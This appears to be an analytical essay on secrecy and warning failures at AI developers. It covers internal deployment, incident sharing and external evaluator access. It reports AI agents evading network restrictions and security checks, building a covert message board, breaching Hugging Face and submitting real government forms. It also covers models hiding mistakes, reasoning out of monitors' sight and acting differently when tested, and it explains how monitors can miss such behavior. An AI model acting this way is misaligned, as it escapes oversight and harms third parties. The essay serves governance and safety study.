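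Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that let OpenAI take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause from its departure papers and told most former employees that it was releasing them from the promise. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar clauses. It said it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

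Security can't justify a non-disparagement clause, because a confidentiality agreement already forbids former staff to reveal secrets. The clause also forbids them to criticize the company using public facts. OpenAI plainly meant its clause to prevent criticism, so it is not a pure case of structural secrecy, although it may have kept safety warnings quiet without anyone at the company having thought about them. The number of warnings it stopped is unknown. Confidentiality agreements remain in force, though whistleblower laws now limit them in some places.

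### Models that only employees use

Most of what the public learns from papers, system cards and former employees is about models it can already use. A developer can use a model internally for months before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

Such a delay can be good for safety. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. But a company may also keep a model back because it is too useful to share. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and only a fifth expected public release. One researcher expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and use it to produce the cheaper models they sell. Another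 called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information". The researchers also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting.

Once a model is public, users find faults and companies often fix them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use removes this check but still affects the public, because companies use their internal models to build the next ones. Apollo Research's 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a company might give a large role in AI research to a model that secretly pursues its own aims. The model could then influence how the company trains and tests its successors, and nobody outside could notice. The report's other main worry is that a few people with exclusive use of very capable models could gain a great deal of power unobserved.

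Employees also tend to give an internal model more than a customer could, such as access to the company's own code and computers.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards are in place, and who oversees them. Some of this could go into private reports to regulators instead of public documents. That seems sensible for the details of safeguards, which an attacker could study. Knowing who in the company has the authority to switch a model off seems less useful to an attacker.

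### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The public then knew that the model existed and was extremely good at mathematics. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) revealed that the company had paused access to the same model because of its behavior.

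The model could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests, designed for models with shorter tasks, missed some of what it did once employees began to use it. In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions were to post entries on GitHub, a public site for software. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside contact, then posted its entry there. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that had stopped it. It told the user what it was doing.

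OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, so a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result the company would never have approved. After the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. The company then restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks before it published.

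Nobody knew about this hazard at first. Once OpenAI employees saw it, the news reached people who could pause the model, and they did, so structural secrecy did not prevent a response in this case. The episode is a good argument for a period of restricted, closely monitored internal use before any release.

Outsiders learned of the failures after OpenAI had paused the model, repaired it and turned it back on. OpenAI gave no dates for those steps, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was. OpenAI alone judged whether the repairs were good enough. It rated all the bad actions that its new safeguards missed as low-severity, including one in which the model tried, for no good reason, to connect to other employees' computing environments. An outside reviewer might have agreed with those ratings, but OpenAI does not seem to have asked one.

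The contest entry makes the delay look worse. OpenAI took the entry down quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries credited its method. One of the six came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, so this training method had reached a competitor's model before Anthropic could read how the method got out.

### What rivals tell each other

Companies train their models in similar ways, so a failure at one is likely to turn up at another. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test in the summer of 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Evidence of those incidents must already have existed, but people looked for it only after hearing of a case elsewhere.

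*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. As with OpenAI's contest entry, a model acted on the real world when its developer had meant to keep the work contained. If Anthropic had noticed the May applications at once, it could have prevented the August ones and told its rivals, who could then have checked what their own models were able to reach.

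When companies keep their failures secret, others can take longer to learn of the same problems. Suppose six companies each have a one-in-ten chance every month of running into a certain failure. A company that relies on its own experience would learn of it after ten months on average. The first of the six to run into it would do so after about two months on average (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 2.1), and could then warn the rest. The real benefit would be smaller, because companies don't always recognize a failure when they see one, and one company's fix may not work on another's model.

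The companies do share some information under a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may exchange information about weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, which makes it easier for a company to tell a rival something embarrassing. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have already shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

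This is progress, but most of the published examples concern attacks by outsiders. A model that misbehaves while an employee is using it could count as a weakness or as a capability of concern, since the agreement mentions model autonomy, but companies don't have to report it. The agreement also leaves out non-member developers, including xAI and all the Chinese companies, although the Forum plans to try sharing with some non-members. Because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI warned anyone about its long-running model before July.

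The main disagreement is over near misses, in which something went wrong but did no serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum wants to leave these mostly to voluntary sharing. It argues that companies will tell rivals less about near misses if doing so can lead to a penalty, and that regulators who demand a report on every anomaly will receive more than they can handle. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends that governments require companies to report near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that governments test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

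The recent record supports GovAI, because so many incidents became known only after a public scandal. Legal protection would also address much of the fear of penalties that the Forum describes. The Forum's worry about paperwork is still reasonable, as NASA's experience suggests.

Other arrangements are still being planned. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as modelled on the American financial industry's self-regulator. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that in October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, so that lessons would not stay within one company or country.

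### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

Some people think AI companies are far too open. The best-known version of this argument is *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that within about three or four years companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and he thought AGI would decide who had military superiority.

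His next premise was that China would steal it. Thousands of people had access to the companies' most important secrets, with almost no vetting or compartmentalization. He predicted that the companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months. But he thought the secrets could be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people at a company needed the details of any one breakthrough. The company could vet, isolate and monitor those people with the government's help.

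Security matters for safety because it protects the size of the lead. The United States could spend an extra six months making a dangerous system safe if it were one or two years ahead, but would have to race if it were only one or two months ahead. Aschenbrenner answers complaints that security slows research by arguing that a lead that grows at 90% of full speed is better than one lost because a rival has stolen everything. The comparison overstates his case, since a thief still needs engineers and hardware, but the basic point is sound.

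Aschenbrenner also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements of graphite. German scientists, relying on a faulty measurement of their own, chose heavy water over graphite for their reactor, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed their bomb project. Some historians doubt that the error was decisive, because the German army later learned that purer graphite might work and rejected it as too expensive.

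One objection is that strict security would slow safety research in particular. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, by an Apollo Research staff member, argues that most current safety work consists of experiments on the strongest model available, so it needs many people with wide access. Under strict security, researchers would wait for approvals, see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to talk to. The paper still concludes that strict security is worth the slowdown, and the arithmetic supports this. Even if security halved the speed of safety research, a developer with a one-year lead could do six months' worth, compared with two months' worth for a developer with a two-month lead and no slowdown.

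*Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 critique, argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. That may be true of governments, but it does little to help a company decide whether to secure its servers.

The strongest objection is that an American developer two years ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival, and secrecy gives it no reason to spend those weeks on safety. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over the effort eventually, which would end the domestic race. Without a takeover, most of the safety margin he described would not exist.

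### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's departure agreement, now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025, he argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that companies would probably build AGI before 2030 and would, by default, hide it for months. He argued that they would want to avoid a public backlash, keep rivals from speeding up, and escape a government shutdown. He guessed that new capabilities already existed for three to nine months before companies announced them.

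Under secrecy, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo distinguishes faults that an AI system would not hide from faults that would lead it to prevent people from noticing and correcting them. He expects at least a few hidden faults in a hurried project that relied on AI for much of the work, and one could be enough for a catastrophe once AI is more capable than people. Even if the AI were safe, the few people who controlled it would have unprecedented power.

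He wants companies to publish their internal models' scores once these pass a threshold, and to explain in public why they believe the models are safe. He does not want them to publish weights. Under his proposal, companies would also let employees criticize the explanation without asking permission, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into looking for faults. The figure is a guess, and extra people help only if they know what to look for, though at Oak Ridge one such visitor was enough.

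Kokotajlo once believed that openness would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out through spying. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

This is the weakest part of his case. American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so an announcement could tell them a great deal. They could put more money into an approach once they knew it had worked for a rival. Ten thousand outside accounts would also give a competitor many more chances to copy a model by collecting its answers, though monitoring would make that harder.

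Openness might not spread power. A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that power will belong to whoever chooses the system's goals, and that no existing institution lets the public take part in that choice. But people who know a decision is coming can at least try to influence it.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both want to protect model weights from theft, and Aschenbrenner's argument requires secrecy about weights and training methods but not about failures. A company can disclose failures while keeping its methods secret, as OpenAI did when it described what had gone wrong with its long-running model without explaining how it had trained it. Under Kokotajlo's proposals, outsiders would have been testing that model while employees were still using it, and could have objected before OpenAI restored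 access.

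## Warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself using tools such as a command line. The agents mainly responsible ran on a research model that only a small number of OpenAI employees used and the company did not intend to release. Some employees had noticed warning signs more than six weeks before the breach, but the leaders who handled the next alarm did not know what those employees had seen.

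### Who knew what

In the fullest account, a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal service asking other agents to upload a missing file it needed. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but others found notes there and added their own, and the service gradually became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. The report does not identify the team or whom it told.

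On Saturday 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service that held the message board. The next day, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it. OpenAI also reported a flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. According to the technical report, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Dane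 Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that they had not been aware of the agents' covert communication at that point.

OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face a day later, as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems set off an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies found that they had been tracing the same credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

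OpenAI first described the message board on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that the company gave the talk after the organizers approached it and did not publish the new information in a blog post or report at the time. The technical report, which describes what staff had seen in May and June, came out three weeks later.

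### Did anyone hold the knowledge?

Somebody at OpenAI knew about the message board before the breach. The best evidence is the alert dated 27 June, which led responders to the board two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The evidence that anyone knew in late May is weaker, because OpenAI has described what the team observed but has not published a message or note from the time. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

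That gap makes it hard to correct for hindsight. The term "message board" describes something that investigators fully understood only in July and August. In May, the team may have seen an agent reading and writing odd files and thought little of it. The report also does not give the number of other alerts that on-call staff handled in June. If there were hundreds, this one would have stood out much less than it does in a timeline that ends with a break-in.

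Nobody at OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind the breach until a week after it ended, although the evidence was in the company's records. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the research organizations METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages on a message board. OpenAI already had software that read chains of thought for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. The agents' part in the breach is therefore more like the link between cold and O-ring damage, which was in NASA's files before anyone plotted it. Structural secrecy better describes what happened to the knowledge about the message board.

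### Did ordinary structure keep it from those deciding?

On 5 July OpenAI's leaders knew that something had compromised an important service, but they lacked the two earlier observations. The compromise looked like a software problem, so the responders repaired the software. Agents found new weaknesses within about a day of the restart. With the earlier observations, the compromise would have looked more like a problem with the models, which had been searching for weaknesses and telling one another what they found. Jesse Moore at NASA had been in a similar position with the seal erosion.

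The observation in late May could have been the most useful, because the research model was still in training. If somebody had recognized the problem then, OpenAI might have corrected the model instead of just confining it better. OpenAI later found that some training runs had rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply during one run. The agents that built the second message board had trained while the first one existed.

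OpenAI accepted much of this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published the same day as the technical report. The company had conceded in the report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote in the post that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

### Did the checkers depend on OpenAI?

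Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems without relying on OpenAI, but it could not have seen the hazard before it became an attack. There is no sign that any outside evaluator knew about the message board in May or June. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research later examined a week in July that began after the missed warnings.

OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to management, and a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is supposed to provide independent oversight. Both reviewed the company's response to the breach. The report does not show that either had heard about the message board beforehand, and they would normally have needed employees to tell them.

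State attorneys general depend less on a developer's cooperation than outside evaluators do, because they can demand documents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and that others asked the company to preserve internal records. Those records could show what the team wrote down in May and who read it, but a subpoena issued after the breach comes too late to help prevent it.

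### Why the warnings went no further

OpenAI's explanation is mainly about coordination. The company concluded that recognizing this kind of behavior may require people from several teams, including security, safety, and alignment (the effort to make models act as their developers intend). A researcher who saw agents exchanging notes might have thought it was a quirk of training, while a security engineer might have wondered what else the agents could access.

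Boundaries between teams could plausibly explain what happened in late May, but they explain 27 June less well. By then, people responding to a security alert had found the message board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it, or did not know that it mattered. The information seems to have stopped on its way up the hierarchy from the responders.

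The nature of the test probably made the June alert less alarming. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a responder would expect roughly this kind of suspicious network activity, and tracing the alert to the test must have seemed to explain it innocently. Cheating was also familiar, because models often find unintended ways to score well. OpenAI says that it had patched the vast majority of the cases it had observed. The same actions by an outside hacker would easily have fit one of OpenAI's traditional categories of safety or security incident, but the company acknowledges that agents' behavior does not always fit them.

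Still, OpenAI had paused its long-running model over similar behavior, so at least some employees thought such behavior was a good reason to stop. Without a date for that pause, it is impossible to tell whether the on-call staff in June could have learned from it.

Timing may have contributed too. The June alert came on a Saturday, and the investigation of the compromised service began on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. An on-call employee may have had few colleagues to ask. This is a guess, since OpenAI's report contains nothing about staffing.

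### The warning that did reach executives

In September the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed OpenAI's top executives months before the breach because they feared the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which republished part of the New York Times story.

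The executives read the emails, replied, and chose speed. Structural secrecy therefore can't explain why this warning failed, and the headline is slightly misleading in suggesting that they overlooked the emails. Their choice may also have caused some of the later ignorance, since the employees wanted closer monitoring of the tests, which OpenAI lacked in July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

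The evidence for the warnings is fairly good, because the newspaper saw the messages. But the employees are anonymous, and their emails seem to have been about poor monitoring in general. Nothing published suggests that the employees told executives about the message board.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times story, adds that, according to the two employees, the company introduced no further security measures after the emails. Others at OpenAI told the newspaper that its president, Greg Brockman, and Stuckey made many of the everyday decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated internal channels for raising concerns. Even if those channels work well, they can't make an executive act on a warning.

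Employees had complained about other kinds of security for years. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which cites five people familiar with the matter, reports that staff raised concerns internally even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. A company that neglects its defenses against spies to save time may well neglect monitoring its own models too, though the work is different.

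Release pressure is a less convincing explanation for the decisions in June and July, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the breach. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, at the same time, so a deadline may have made staff reluctant to stop, but no published message shows that it did.

### Did need-to-know rules play a part?

There is no evidence that a formal need-to-know rule stopped any of these warnings. OpenAI's report does not name such a rule as a cause, and neither do the accounts of the employees' emails.

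The suspicion is reasonable because few people used the research model, and OpenAI's information tenting had once kept even senior staff out of some projects. But a model can have few users without there being a rule against discussing its faults. The responders in June found out about the message board without reported difficulty, and nobody has suggested that they lacked permission to tell their leaders.

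OpenAI would have had little reason to draw attention to a secrecy rule that had backfired, so its silence proves little. Its remedies are somewhat better evidence. If compartmentalization had blocked the warning, the company would probably have given safety and security staff access to more projects, or at least promised to. Its published plan instead focuses on monitoring, containment and escalation, and tightens control over model weights. The team's messages from May and the list of people with access to the research model could settle whether compartmentalization blocked the warning.

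The likeliest account for now is that the team in May had no clear instruction to report what it saw, the responders in June thought they had explained it, and the leaders in July fixed the part of the problem they were facing. This account doesn't require anyone to have hidden anything, so the message board is a good example of structural secrecy even without a need-to-know rule.

### What OpenAI changed

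OpenAI's August plan adds a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing plan for safety incidents. The procedure is supposed to define how serious various kinds of behavior are and which ones staff must escalate. Examples include trying to get past a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorization, and getting around another company's security controls. Staff who found a message board today would therefore have to escalate it, even if they thought they knew the cause.

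The company also promised to specify which teams must take part in a response and who has authority to pause a test, isolate a system, notify victims or approve a restart. OpenAI described these assignments as future work and did not publish the names or positions of those who would be responsible. The published account also does not identify who approved the restart on 7 July.

OpenAI also now requires software to monitor the chain of thought of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model can use tools during reinforcement learning or an evaluation. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody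 saw enough reason to stop it.

If both steps took the full time, agents could continue for about an hour after the software detected them. That would probably have been fast enough in July, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold inside Hugging Face to administrator-level control of several of its systems. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

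OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of the same behavior, and they may do worse with something new. The monitors also depend on models continuing to write down their plans, as the agents in this case did very openly. The report gives no false alarm rate, and staff will learn to dismiss the monitors if they page people too often.

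The reforms would help more with the warnings of May and June than with the two employees' emails, which had already reached the company's leaders. But responders who could pause a test themselves wouldn't have to persuade an executive first, so an executive's bad decision would do less damage. OpenAI has also shown it will accept some delay. It paused some of its training after the breach, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

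### The dispute over the Preparedness team

While OpenAI was centralizing its incident response, it was spreading out the work of assessing dangers in advance. Its Preparedness team had studied whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

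The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on self-improving AI. The accounts still differ on whether the people who do the work form a team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

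TNW raises the concern that no single team now has a complete view, but it also presents the case for the change. Colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and specialists who work beside the engineers may notice a problem sooner. That argument is good for a danger within one field, such as a model's knowledge of viruses, but weaker for something like the message board, which took knowledge of training, security and alignment to understand. Jain could combine what the teams know, but would have to rely on what each leader chose to report, as the top tier of NASA's launch reviews did.

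The reorganization came after the missed warnings, so it can't have caused them. The Preparedness team still existed in May and June, and nobody has shown that it knew about the message board either. Making one team responsible for putting all the information together does little good if the information doesn't reach that team.

### What the wider review found

After the breach, OpenAI began a much broader review of what its models had done during training and testing. In an update on 25 September, it said it had notified "dozens of third parties" about cases in which its models may have bypassed security controls, made an online service less available or otherwise affected a website. Governments, universities and public agencies ran some of the sites.

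Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*, objects that the company described attacks as "interactions" and did not say how many incidents occurred. OpenAI rated most of the cases as lower in severity, and Marcus, a persistent critic of the company, asks about the rest. His question is fair, because without a total, readers cannot tell how many cases were more serious.

杨 cites a New York Times count of more than ten incidents in which OpenAI's systems tried to break into organizations without being told to, invented data, covered up their own mistakes or put files on the public internet. Some of the targets were websites of US government agencies.

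OpenAI found many of these cases by going back through old records, so in most of them there may have been no warning to pass on. Better escalation would not have helped where there was no warning, but closer monitoring might have. The affected organizations could search their own systems for traces once OpenAI had told them what to look for. To judge whether OpenAI had rated the cases correctly, they would also need OpenAI's records of what its models had been doing and why.

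## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

An outside evaluator that can only send prompts to a model and read the answers will notice if the model explains how to make a nerve agent, but may not notice if it refuses only because it has recognized a test. Checking for that requires access to the model's reasoning, its internal workings or the developer's records, and the developer decides whether to grant it. Developers have good reasons to be careful, because much of what helps an evaluator would also help a thief or a competitor.

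### The model and the facts about it

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three dimensions of external access, namely access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed.

In this scheme, black-box access can give an evaluator much more than a customer gets. The evaluator still only sends prompts and reads outputs, but the outputs may include the raw chain of thought, and the developer may supply earlier checkpoints or a version without safeguards. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own examples) and some numbers from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access adds full access to activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer, and to gradients, which show how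 the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

Information about the model covers its training data, its safeguards, the instructions and tools it will have when deployed, and the developer's own test results. A developer can disclose a little or a lot of each. For its own tests, disclosure can range from a short statement, perhaps only a yes or no, about whether any results conflict with the evaluator's, to full reports and transcripts.

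Neither kind of access fully replaces the other. An evaluator limited to prompts would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase, that makes a model misbehave), even with the entire training dataset. Someone with full access to the internals would still have to ask the company which tools it plans to connect to the model.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued against relying on prompts in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which prompts they think of. They may also misjudge why a model gave an answer, because they see only the answer. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, their term for access to documents, data and the findings of internal tests.

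If an evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of tests). For a model that people use a million times a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures a day. These estimates assume that the tests resemble real use.

### Three Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the two kinds of access into three Access Levels, which they match to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

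| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can detect | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and outputs, raw chains of thought, checkpoints and versions without safeguards; an outline of the training topics, a description of the safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | Obvious dangerous abilities and obvious weaknesses in the safeguards | The developer's account of its training and test results |
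| 2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities, the safety filters' response to each prompt, and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | Abilities that safety training has suppressed, and more specific weaknesses in the filters | The contents of the training data and the raw results of internal tests |
| 3 | Also activations and gradients, the filters themselves, a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | Internal signs that a model recognizes a test or underperforms on purpose, and mistakes in the developer's own tests | That the records are complete |

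They suggest Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, Level 2 for a model that is much more capable than the last one, and Level 3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. They consider Level 2 clearly feasible for today's companies. Level 3 was largely hypothetical when they wrote in January 2026, because no outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box access on a closed model.

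At every level, an evaluator also has to trust that the model it tested is the one the public or the company's staff will use. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. The paper suggests giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. The number alone would not stop a dishonest developer, but it would prevent accidental mix-ups, and cryptography might later make the number verifiable.

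The levels were meant to give everyone the same vocabulary, but they have only partly done so. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the three levels but places raw chains of thought in Level 2. So when a company says it gave an evaluator "Level 1 access", that may or may not include access to the model's reasoning.

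### What each kind of access adds

Many products show users only a summary of the chain of thought. The raw text is more useful to an evaluator because it can help show why a model failed. If a model fails a hacking test, its reasoning may show whether it lacked the skill, refused, or failed on purpose.

But models increasingly don't need to write their reasoning down. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without showing any work. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. An evaluator who reads the chain of thought could therefore miss a good deal of the model's reasoning.

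Evaluators can use a version without safeguards to see what the model can do once somebody gets past them. If the public version refuses a question about viruses, the evaluator learns that the safeguards block that question, but not what information the model could give without them. Someone who stole the model and removed the safeguards would get that information.

Fine-tuning lets an evaluator train the model on examples of a dangerous task and see whether abilities appear that prompting did not bring out. This gives a better estimate of the worst case. Fine-tuning also shows how cheaply someone could undo the model's safety training, which researchers have done with Meta's open model Llama 2.

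Seeing a model's word probabilities mostly saves evaluators effort. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 70% of the time. An evaluator who asks it 100 times will get an estimate that could easily be off by nine percentage points, but one who can see the probabilities can read off the 70% after asking once. The saving is smaller for long tasks that take a model hundreds of steps.

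Access to training data helps an evaluator tell whether a model is reasoning or recalling something it has seen. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which impressed researchers in 2023 by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. People had already posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, so the model may have adapted one. The distinction matters more when the task is designing a pathogen, because a model that can only repeat a published method is less dangerous than one that can fix a method that fails.

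Preparing records for an outside evaluator can expose a hazard before the evaluator reads them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organizations' real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

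### Models that recognize a test

The best evidence that evaluation awareness distorts tests comes from experiments that changed what a model believed about its situation.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI to measure how often the model o3 took covert actions, meaning that it secretly did something it should not. When the researchers edited o3's chain of thought to remove remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks into other reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. o3 thus took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned being tested. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have found this, because it can read the reasoning but not edit it.

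Models don't always write down their suspicions that they are being tested. Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model with probes, simple statistical tools for detecting a particular idea in a model's activations. According to Apollo, the model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while the internal methods found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness, some kinds of misbehavior increased.

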